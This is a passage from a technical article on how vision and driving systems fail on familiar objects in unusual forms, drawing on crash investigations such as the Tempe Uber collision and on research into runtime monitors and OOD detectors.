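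The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), surveyed a dozen makers of automated systems, and none said its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was meant for vehicles crossing the car's path. On a test track, NHTSA found that a Tesla Model S avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither that car nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect.

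Williston is therefore a well-documented failure to detect a known kind of object, but a doubtful case of semantic shift. The camera model may have seen too few trailers from the side in training, or the engineers may have made the system disregard signals that didn't look like a vehicle ahead, to avoid false alarms. The published data fit both explanations. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot, whose design allowed him to stop paying attention. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

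A similar crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a Tesla Model 3 that hit a truck crossing a highway from a farm's access road. That truck was also upright. Because Teslas had already hit upright trucks before the Taiwan crash, it is harder to attribute that crash to the truck lying on its side.

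### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona

The best moment-by-moment record of a system's output comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The test operator behind the wheel was looking down and streaming a television show on her phone.

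The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each change of label. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
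| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her but never labelled her a pedestrian, a failure of perception that lasted more than five seconds. The wrong label did not have to be fatal, because the car's response also depended on what the software did each time the label changed.

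The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The woman was moving steadily across the road, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it relabelled her. Whenever the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough to produce a path, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

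The last few seconds show what this cost. Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), the car would cover

$$20 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6} \approx 25.7 \text{ metres}$$

during that time and slow to 15.1 metres per second. Stopping from that speed would take another $15.1^2/(2 \times 7)$, or about 16.3 metres. By this rough calculation, the car needed 42 metres in all, so it had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. It had first detected her 3.5 seconds before that deadline. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, almost a second too late.

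The planning software was also designed to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm, without alerting the operator. If braking within its set limit could no longer prevent a collision, it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and its brakes could not prioritize competing commands. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

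Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changed. With that change alone, the system might have detected that something was crossing the road, whatever label it assigned. Uber also replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that the sensors had captured enough information to recognise her. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new version contained many changes, the result does not show which of them mattered.

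The mislabelling looks like semantic shift, but this can't be confirmed. "Pedestrian" was in the category set, and a person pushing a bicycle has an unusual outline and an unusual relation to another object. Darkness is a poor explanation for the lidar labels, since lidar supplies its own light, and the system reported no sensor fault. However, the automation report doesn't describe the training data, so there is no way to tell whether people pushing bicycles were rare in it.

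The NTSB gives a different reason for the failure to classify the woman and predict her goal. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design did not account for jaywalkers. This could mean that the perception model relied on the surroundings, as a model does when it misses a cow on a beach, or it could refer only to the prediction stage. According to the NTSB's final accident report, the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still use her speed to predict a crossing if it kept labelling her a pedestrian. On that account, the missing crosswalk explains the missing goal but not the wrong label.

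### A bending bus and a pickup towed backwards

Two later recalls involved objects in uncommon arrangements, but the companies attributed both to errors in predicting movement. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software in 300 cars in April 2023 after one of them ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise said the car had recognised the bus and identified that it could bend. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting the rear section's movement based on where it expected the hidden front section to go, and the car braked too late when the rear section slowed.

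Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in February 2024 because two of its cars had hit the same pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle that put it across two lanes. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup's orientation did not match the tow truck's.

The known categories are a bus and a pickup, and neither company reported a wrong label. The pickup case is closer to semantic shift. Vehicles normally move in the direction they face, but this one was moving backwards at an angle because it was attached to another vehicle. If the system identified both vehicles but not the connection between them, it misread a relation, which is a failure of perception. If it identified the connection and still predicted the wrong path, only prediction failed. Waymo's explanation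 does not make clear which happened.

The articulated bus is a weaker case of semantic shift, because such buses are common in San Francisco and the problem arose from a section that the car could no longer see. Both explanations also come from the companies whose software failed.

### A collapsed lung without a drain

Unlike the crash records, an audit of a medical model includes a count of successes as well as failures. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already being treated.

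Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues tested a neural network on a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2020). The dataset had no label for chest drains, so a radiologist marked which pneumothorax images showed one. The team then compared the network's AUROC on cases with and without a drain.

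| Pneumothorax cases included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Put another way, the network ranked an untreated case below a picture without the condition 23% of the time, compared with 6% for a treated case. The overall figure does not show this gap, just as a detector's overall recall may not show its failures on people in winter coats. The network does worse on the patients it is supposed to find, since those with a drain have already been diagnosed.

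The label is correct in both groups, which differ in an attribute that accompanies the disease but is not part of it. If a hospital used such a network to screen new patients, few of those with collapsed lungs would have a drain, and this attribute difference would move the network's performance towards the lower figure.

The figures do not prove that the network relied on the drain. Doctors may leave a small pneumothorax untreated, and small ones are harder to see, so some of the gap could remain even if the network did not use drains at all. Digitally removing the drain from an image without changing the lung would separate the two explanations. The network was a research model, so the audit measures a risk and does not document harm to patients.

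### What the records leave out

A failure rate cannot be calculated from crash reports alone, because nobody files a report when a car slows down, changes lanes and drives past an obstacle. One known collision with an overturned truck would mean a failure rate of 10% if cars with the same system had encountered ten such trucks, and 0.01% if they had encountered 10,000.

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes together with the number of miles driven with automated systems switched on. This would give a crash rate per mile, which is useful for comparing systems, but not a crash rate per overturned truck encountered, because no one would know how many the cars had passed. The cars' logs can't fully supply that number, because a system that fails to recognise an overturned truck in the next lane may drive past safely and record nothing. To count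 the missed trucks, someone would have to search the stored video independently of the system's labels.

The publicly known cases are also a selected group. Although a man died in the Williston crash, the NTSB did not learn of its circumstances until more than seven weeks later, when NHTSA opened its own investigation. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car was the striking vehicle in two, and in one of those it hit a bent bollard that was partly blocking its lane. A bent bollard is a familiar object with an unfamiliar shape, so this could be a small example of semantic shift, but there is no published timeline of the labels the car's software assigned in that crash. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals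 Lax Attitude*, Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

Collections of striking failures have the same bias. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, hand-picked 12 scenes from publicly reported problems, including train wagons that a driving system labelled as buses and a truck carrying traffic lights. They attribute five of the scenes to perception, one to planning and six to both. Such a list helps engineers think of things to test, but those proportions don't measure how often each stage fails on the road.

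Loukas and colleagues introduce the 12 scenes as cases that caused failures, but for five of them they write only that the scene can or may confuse a system. One of these is a horse-drawn wagon that a perception system "may not" recognise. Other scenes fall outside semantic shift. In one, a dense spray of water hides a pedestrian dummy, which is corruption. In another, a car stops because it can't interpret a police officer's hand signals.

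Even when investigators obtain a log, they usually depend on the company that built the system to help interpret it. Only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the data from the Williston car, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the data, the playback and the simulation, and the chief of staff of its self-driving unit was one of the three group members listed on the automation report. Uber's involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and they were damaging to the company, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

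A log also records a system's classifications without the reasons for them. The Tempe timeline contains the label "vehicle" but not the features of the woman or her bicycle that produced it. Besides the training data, an investigator would need the model itself to test whether it recognised the same woman without the bicycle, or with the bicycle on a crosswalk.

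## Tests of monitors meant to catch it

A safety monitor has to judge each image within moments, without knowing the correct label. Researchers have tested many monitors on novelty and corruption, but few have tested one on a known object with unfamiliar attributes or in an unusual position, so much of the evidence about semantic shift is indirect.

### What should set off the alarm

Guérin and colleagues want monitors to flag the inputs that a model gets wrong. The inputs it gets right form the model's scope, $D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts these inputs and rejects all others. Retraining the model changes its scope, so the perfect monitor changes too. A perfect OOD monitor, however, depends only on the task and the training data, so it would raise the same alarms for a good model as for a bad one.

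Four pictures from their paper show how the two targets differ. The team took the pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and brightened some of them. The model is a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Picture | Model's answer | Alarm, if the target is unfamiliar images | Alarm, if the target is wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, unaltered | Right | False | False |
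| Frog, unaltered | Wrong | False | Correct |
| Cat, at the highest brightness | Right | Correct | False |
| Dog, brightened | Wrong ("plane") | Correct | Correct |

The frog is a dangerous case because an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor will probably let it through. The bright cat is like a pedestrian in a ski suit whom the detector still finds. Rejecting such an input gains nothing and discards an answer the system could have used.

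It is also unclear when a picture becomes "unfamiliar". The network is right on 93.7% of unaltered pictures, and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness, but these figures don't show at which level the pictures stop being familiar. Anyone with labelled test pictures can count the network's wrong answers without having to decide this.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD monitor, which they simulated by using the known origin of each test picture. They used 27 test sets and two network designs. On the novelty sets, the monitor caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors, because it accepted all ordinary pictures, including those the model got wrong. It did worse on corruptions and adversarial attacks.

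The brightness figures show why. The network makes about 630 errors on 10,000 unaltered pictures and 4,480 on 10,000 pictures at the third of the four brightness levels (the first is unaltered). A monitor that rejects every bright picture in the combined set catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but also rejects 5,520 correct answers. If the bright pictures were at the second level instead, it would catch only 76% of the errors and reject 8,040 correct answers.

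The same arithmetic applies to the invented detector used earlier to illustrate a change of season, which finds 95% of pedestrians in summer clothing and 60% in winter clothing. Suppose a monitor flags every winter outfit and nothing else. In July, when 2% of pedestrians wear winter clothing, the detector misses 57 of every 1,000 pedestrians and the monitor catches 8 of those misses. In January, when 90% wear it, the detector misses 365 and the monitor catches 360. A team would therefore judge the same monitor nearly useless if it ran the test in July and nearly perfect if it ran the test in January. In both months, the detector would already have found 60% of the people the monitor flagged.

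The choice of target also affected how six monitors ranked across all 54 combinations of test set and network. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of a network's internal values on training pictures and rejects any input whose values fall outside that range. It was clearly the most cautious of the six at catching errors, but the OOD scores did not show this.

None of the 27 test sets contained semantic shift, so these results support the argument about targets but don't show how any monitor would handle an overturned truck. Ferreira and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, still want tests to include each kind of threat, because a monitor may catch errors of one kind and miss those of another. On this view, a test set should include overturned trucks, but an alarm on one should count as correct only if the model got that truck wrong.

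### The survey's verdicts on each kind of monitor

The survey groups monitors by whether they examine the input image, the network's internal values, its output or another sensor. It warns that conflicting results and differing test methods rule out firm conclusions about which works best.

The simplest monitors measure properties of an image, such as its noise or lighting, and compare them with those of the training images. Ferreira and colleagues consider these monitors good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but not at finding novelty or semantic shift. This is plausible because a sharp photograph of a truck on its side can have the same brightness and noise as one of an upright truck.

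An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It learns to do this well for the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. Ferreira and colleagues think this method is more likely to detect semantic shift because the autoencoder must learn something about the images' content. But the autoencoder and the model it monitors may learn different things. For example, the autoencoder could rebuild a long coat accurately while the pedestrian detector missed the person wearing it.

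Size is a further difficulty. Suppose an overturned truck fills 2% of the picture and the autoencoder's error on those pixels is five times the usual amount. The average error over the whole picture rises by only 8%, which a monitor could easily mistake for normal variation. (These figures are invented.)

Other monitors read the values inside the network as it processes an image. They can react to what the model has learned, which a check on the raw image can't do. The survey calls this information "invaluable", but results vary with the layer and the dataset, and researchers have not agreed on how to choose a layer.

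Monitors that use output scores take little compute and are easy to add. According to the survey, they show promise for detecting novelty, corruption and adversarial attacks, but do worse at detecting the model's errors. They have another weakness with object detectors, because a detector that misses a truck returns no box for it, and so there is no score to check.

Some output monitors look for contradictions over time. One flags objects that flicker in and out of a video, and another learns how labels normally change between frames and how large a box should be at each position. These checks need no examples of strange objects. In the Tempe crash, the label of the woman with the bicycle changed repeatedly within a few seconds, the kind of pattern these monitors look for. They would not catch a truck that the model misses in every frame or labels "building" in every frame.

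A second sensor can expose such a steady error. Besides the lidar check, the survey describes a check that compares detections from two cameras to find missed objects. If both cameras feed the same model, though, the model may miss the truck in both images. Lidar is more independent, but it can't verify an object's category.

The survey's judgments about monitors for semantic shift rest more on reasoning than on measurement. For distributional shift, it lists tests with artificial corruptions, simulated weather and lighting, and altered driving or drone images, but it names no test set for semantic shift. Autoencoders may work better than simple image checks, as the survey suggests, but none of the tests it lists compares the two on cases such as a winter coat or an overturned truck.

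### What OOD detectors respond to

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD so that its images would differ from the training data in category but as little as possible in other ways. They used it to test nine detectors on 13 networks. The simplest detector flags an image when its largest softmax probability is low. Most of the others are newer and use the network's raw scores or the values in one of its last layers.

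The team also tested the detectors on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of known categories, and counted these as covariate shift. Some would be semantic shift in the sense used here, since a plush dog has attributes that real dogs lack, but the dataset mixes such changes with changes of artistic style.

To make the comparison fair, the team sorted the pictures by their distance from the nearest training picture, as measured by a separate network. Even at similar distances, three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) reacted more strongly to the renditions than to new categories.

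The AUROC figures below come from the main experiment. In the first two columns of numbers, the bad images are those from new categories. In the last two, they are all the images the network got wrong.

| Detector | New categories against ordinary photos | New categories against renditions | Errors, ordinary photos and new categories | Errors, renditions and new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
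| Softmax | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 | 0.761 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 | 0.689 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.363 | 0.848 | 0.715 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.831 | 0.664 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 | 0.671 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.350 | 0.657 | 0.479 |

When the known objects appeared in ordinary photographs, no newer detector beat softmax by as much as 0.01 at finding new categories. When they appeared in renditions, the newer detectors all scored below 0.5, meaning that a known object in an unfamiliar style usually scored as more anomalous than an object from a new category. Softmax was best at finding errors in both tests.

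Max-Logit was slightly better than softmax at detecting new categories but worse at catching the network's errors. The two methods ranked the new categories almost identically, and Max-Logit's small advantage came from treating more of the network's errors on ordinary photographs as familiar. This helps if only new categories count as bad, but a monitor meant to catch errors should flag those photographs.

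Another experiment suggests that some of these alarms have little to do with what the network has learned. The team ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. No image can be familiar to such a network, so AUROC should have been about 0.5, and on ImageNet-OOD it was. But the detectors confidently flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and treated noisy ones as familiar. Blur and noise change pixels across the whole image, and a clear picture of an overturned truck has neither, so good results on corrupted images are weak evidence that a detector would flag the truck.

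A harmless change can also set off the newer detectors. When the team zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still identified the bird with 98% confidence. The softmax score still rated the zoomed picture as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. ReAct's score rated the original as more familiar than over 99% of that dataset, but the zoomed picture as more familiar than only 61.4%. This is only one picture, but a monitor that reacted the same way to new clothes would raise many needless alarms.

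Yang and colleagues cite four papers that found no benefit from newer OOD detectors for detecting a model's errors. One is *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023). Another is by Guérin and colleagues, whose results are more mixed than that. They found that adding ReAct to softmax or Energy helped, most clearly when the target was errors. They used smaller images and different networks, so the disagreement may mean that no detector is best everywhere.

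Detecting errors is also a better target than detecting new categories when the test includes unseen subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training images. Every alarm on an unseen breed counts as false if the target is new categories, because "dog" is a known category. With errors as the target, an alarm is correct if the network classified the dog as a sheep and false if it classified it as a dog. This also avoids having to decide how different a breed must be to count as unfamiliar.

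Softmax has a weakness here too, because it catches only low-confidence errors. A monitor that accepted every answer given with at least 90% confidence would have missed all the difficult poses that Alcorn and colleagues collected, because they selected errors made with at least that confidence. Those poses show that high-confidence errors exist, but not how common they are among errors on unusual poses.

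### Training a monitor on the detector's own misses

Another approach is to train the monitor on examples of failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when the object detector YOLOv8 would miss a person. They ran the detector on 64,115 photographs of people from the MS COCO training set and labelled a photograph "safe" only if the detector found everyone in it. They used 90% of these photographs to train the monitor and the rest to set its alarm threshold.

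The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal values with a description of the image from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. A small angle means the photograph is probably safe.

The team set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs. For each monitor, they then measured the share of people YOLOv8 found in the accepted pictures, including pictures in styles and weather the monitor had not trained on.

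| Test pictures | No monitor | New monitor | Best OOD method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Crafts and toys | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Average of six altered sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD methods were barely better than no monitor, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument about familiar inputs. The new monitor distinguished safe photographs from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.543 for the best of three OOD methods.

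But the OOD methods were trained only on safe photographs, while the new monitor was also trained on failures. A fairer comparison is with a simpler classifier that used the same features and the same safe and unsafe labels, which reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from those labels and from combining the two networks, and little of it from the angle.

The monitor's advantage shrank on new visual domains. Zimmermann and colleagues' results show 71.4% in bad weather and 34.2% on average, although they conclude that the monitor reaches 85% on new domains as well. Rain, snow and fog mostly corrupt the image, but they also affect what people wear. The other sets change the artistic style, and none of the sets isolates an unusual coat or pose.

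The labels may also have trained the monitor to recognise crowds. A photograph is labelled unsafe if the detector misses even one person, so crowded photographs are more likely to be labelled unsafe. Rejecting them would raise the share of people found in the remaining photographs, even if the monitor could not tell unfamiliar people from familiar ones. Reporting results separately for photographs of one person would test this.

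*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combines three monitors for a system that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's design limits. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checks the detector's internal values for signs of an error.

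The paper counts new attributes and interactions, along with new categories, as semantic shift. It describes this shift as harder to detect than corruption because the monitor has to interpret the content of an image. But the experiment doesn't test semantic shift, since the image check measures only those four properties and the altered test images contain only brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise.

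The check on operating limits could still help with semantic shift that accompanies a measurable condition, such as cold weather. If engineers approved a pedestrian detector only for temperatures above 10°C, a lower reading could warn them of winter coats before any appeared. No such limit would predict an overturned truck, which can appear within the approved conditions.

### Traffic lights on the back of a truck

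Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested a monitor on cases much closer to rare interactions. They define a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of individually familiar observations. Their examples come from Tesla cars that reacted to traffic lights carried by a truck and to a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

Their monitor works in three steps:

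1. Twice a second, a separate object detector, OWL-ViT, compares the camera image with a long list of phrases. Each phrase joins an object to a place or situation, such as "near the road".
2. A program puts the matching phrases into a written prompt. The prompt contains worked examples, including a pedestrian whose green balloon a car might mistake for a green light.
3. A language model, text-davinci-003, considers each object in turn. It answers whether the object is common, whether it could affect the car, whether the car can drive safely near it and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. It then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

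The team built 69 cases in the driving simulator CARLA. Twenty were ordinary encounters with stop signs or traffic lights. Sixteen had a stop sign on a billboard or poster, and 18 had a truck carrying a traffic light. In the other 15, an aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train stood in the next lane. The robot is probably a case of novelty, because the car's object detector was trained on MS COCO, which has no robot category. The other four are known objects in a very strange place.

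The monitor was compared with two existing methods. SCOD estimates the uncertainty in the output of the car's object detector. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal values lie from those of ordinary driving scenes.

| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms in ordinary cases | False alarms in other cases, with no anomaly in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 32% | 12% |
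| SCOD | 30% | 5% | 9% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 5% | 37% |
| Language model, given perfect descriptions | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The 32% is a weighted average of 9% for scenes with stop signs and 46% for scenes with traffic lights. A monitor that raises an alarm on nearly half of its observations at ordinary traffic lights would be unusable in a city. Most of the monitor's mistakes came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes detected billboards that weren't there. When the team replaced OWL-ViT's output with perfect descriptions from the simulator, the monitor found every anomaly and raised far fewer false alarms.

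The comparison favours the language model in one respect, because the team set the other two methods to allow 5% false alarms in ordinary cases. A looser threshold would have let them catch more anomalies. The scoring was also lenient for all three methods, since a single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. An anomaly visible for five seconds gives a monitor ten chances to raise an alarm. If each image had an independent 12% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would "detect" the anomaly by luck in $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or 72%, of cases.

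Luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The Mahalanobis method had a false alarm rate of 37% in the same cases and still caught only 48% of the anomalies. Either its alarms must have come in clusters, or the anomalies must have been visible for less than five seconds.

SCOD, which checks the object detector, flagged only 13% of the stop signs on billboards but 63% of the traffic lights on trucks. The truck in those scenes was Tesla's angular Cybertruck, which the car's perception system often failed to detect. SCOD may therefore have responded to the truck's unfamiliar shape, an attribute difference, and not to the lights it was carrying.

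In many of these scenes, the perception system labels everything correctly, so a monitor that looks for labelling errors should raise no alarm, even though the car may stop on a motorway. By Guérin and colleagues' definition, the image is within the model's scope if the task is to find traffic lights, but outside it if the task is to find the lights that the car must obey. This definition works as a target for monitors only when the correct answer includes everything the driving system needs to know.

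The language model detected few ordinary perception errors. In cases without anomalies, it raised an alarm on 9% of the errors, compared with 80% for SCOD, at similar false alarm rates of 42% and 46%. It received only OWL-ViT's phrases, not the output of the car's own object detector. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of monitor together.

### Strange to a human, but not to the robot

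A second experiment tested whether the language model could predict when a robot arm would fail. The arm's control system, CLIPort, had learned from demonstrations how to handle blocks and household objects. It had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another while an extra object lay on the table. The extra object looked nothing like the blocks or bowls in 250 trials and resembled them in another 250. One of the similar objects was a spatula with a square purple head, which lay beside purple blocks.

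The language model received accurate descriptions from the simulator and had to decide whether the extra object might confuse the robot. It largely agreed with human judgement, flagging 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects. An autoencoder flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the other objects.

Agreement with people turned out to be a poor guide to what the robot would do.

| Trials | Alarms when the robot failed | Alarms when it succeeded |
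|---|---|---|
| With a lookalike | 113 of 136 (83%) | 103 of 114 (90%) |
| With another object | 17 of 114 (15%) | 22 of 136 (16%) |
| All | 130 of 250 (52%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |

Overall, the language model was almost as likely to raise an alarm before a success as before a failure. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that many failures had no visible cause. The arm sometimes reached repeatedly for an empty part of the table, and it failed in about 30% of trials even when there was no extra object.

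The purple spatula sometimes fooled the robot, so the monitor's explanations had some basis. But the monitor had no information about which lookalikes this robot could handle. A language model could likewise give a sensible reason why a long coat might keep a car from detecting a pedestrian, even if that car had no trouble with long coats.

The language model's reasoning was also fragile in the driving tests. It often copied the logic of the worked examples instead of examining the new scene. It accepted one stop sign on a billboard because a self-driving car should be able to "recognize and obey stop signs". Listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict in this case and in one of the false alarms.

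### Real photographs and the problem of delay

Loukas and colleagues used a similar design in 2025 on the 12 scenes they had hand-picked from public reports. OWL-ViT described each photograph, and four language models classified the description and gave a confidence score. All four labelled all 12 scenes as anomalies.

This perfect record is almost no evidence that the monitor works, because the test contained no ordinary scenes, and a program that always answered "anomaly" would have done just as well. The team had also given OWL-ViT phrases written for these scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". That phrase already described the unusual relation before the language model received it. A monitor on the road would need a suitable phrase for a scene that nobody had anticipated.

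The four models' confidence scores varied widely. For the truck carrying traffic lights, they were 85%, 60%, 18% and 85%. For a police officer directing traffic, they were 85%, 5%, 82% and 10%. A car that acted only on scores above 50% would have ignored the officer if it used either of two of the models. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was usually more confident than the larger version with 70 billion. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores don't show what a current model would do.

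Both teams suggest that models that accept images directly could remove the need for written phrases. These models would bring a different risk, because the vision-language models in the counting tests often gave the usual number of legs instead of the number in the picture. A monitor that similarly defaulted to describing trucks as upright would miss an overturned one.

Elhafsi and colleagues report how often their monitor checked the road, but not how long it took to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that running two large networks adds "significant overhead" and leave measuring it to future work. Loukas and colleagues propose language models as real-time supervisors, but their results include no response times.

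In the earlier lidar example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second detected an obstacle 120 metres away and needed 64 metres to stop. That leaves 56 metres, or about 1.9 seconds, for the monitor and brakes to respond. A monitor that checks two images per second may use up half a second waiting for the relevant one, leaving about 1.4 seconds for OWL-ViT, the language model and the brakes. The prompt used by Elhafsi and colleagues also makes the language model write answers about every object before it gives its overall verdict, so a busy street would take longer to judge than an empty one.

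One solution is to split the work into two steps. Loukas and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Sinha and colleagues, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast classifier compares the current scene with earlier observations, using the numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model judges whether it is dangerous and chooses a response. A car could start slowing down when the classifier raises an alarm, which would give the language model more time. But the language model can't help if the classifier misses the anomaly.

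### After the alarm

The system also needs a useful way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a simpler control system as the most common response, but a simple controller for a car may still need machine learning to see the road. The usual alternatives are to hand control to a human or to brake. A human may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

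Braking is an especially bad response to the anomalies in the driving experiment, where the car's mistake was to stop for a traffic light on a truck or a stop sign on a billboard, sometimes in the middle of a junction. If the monitor responded by braking, it would cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The car needs to ignore the light or sign and drive on.

When the label is wrong, the system can look for a better one under semantic shift, but not when the object's category is new. For an overturned truck, the broader label "vehicle" may be enough. Suppose a detector gives the truck probabilities of 38% for car, 34% for truck and 28% for building. None of these is convincing, but car and truck together give "vehicle" a probability of 72%.

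This works only if the model splits its probability between related categories. If it gives the truck a 90% probability of being a building, "vehicle" gets 10% at most. If it doesn't detect the truck, there are no probabilities to add. A distant pedestrian in a long coat, who might be mistaken for a post, is just as difficult. The broader category that includes both is something like "upright object", which is too general for the car to predict whether the object might step into the road.

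The survey presents the switch from "truck" to "vehicle" as a possible extension of existing work, not as a tested method. It does mention a drone that uses a hierarchy of categories when looking for an emergency landing site. The drone's monitors also estimate uncertainty and examine parts of the scene at higher resolution.

A closer look of this kind is one way to get a second estimate. It may help with the distant coat, which could become recognisable with more pixels, but it is less likely to help with a nearby overturned truck, which is already large and sharp. For the truck, the system could consult a second model, but models often share weaknesses. In the pose experiments, the detector YOLOv3 recognised only about a quarter of the difficult poses that the classifier Inception-v3 had mislabelled. A second model trained on different data, including more wrecks, might do better than one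 that differed only in design.

The system must also choose between these responses without knowing what caused the alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* points out that an alarm based on a network's internal values doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar or the model misread an ordinary one. The same alarm could therefore come from a dog, which has no label, or a misread truck, which has one. With enough distance, the car can slow down, try for a second estimate and treat the object as an unknown obstacle if that fails. This would be reasonable for both the dog and the truck, but wrong for a stop sign on a billboard.

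## Experiments with training data and training methods

The obvious way to make a detector recognise overturned trucks is to train it on pictures of them, but such pictures are slow to collect. Suppose a combination of object and attributes appears in one image per million. The probability that a training set of a million random images contains no example is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

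Having a 95% chance of finding at least one example requires about three million images. Finding 100 examples on average, which is still not many for training, requires 100 million images.

### Why collecting more footage is slow

Combinations become rare quickly because the odds of separate attributes multiply. Suppose one pedestrian in 50 wears a long coat, one in two has their back to the camera, one in ten appears at dusk and one in 1,000 carries a ladder. If these attributes are independent, one pedestrian in a million has all four. Adding a fifth attribute that one pedestrian in ten has makes it one in ten million, and a set of a million pedestrians then has a 90% chance of containing no example. (These figures are invented.)

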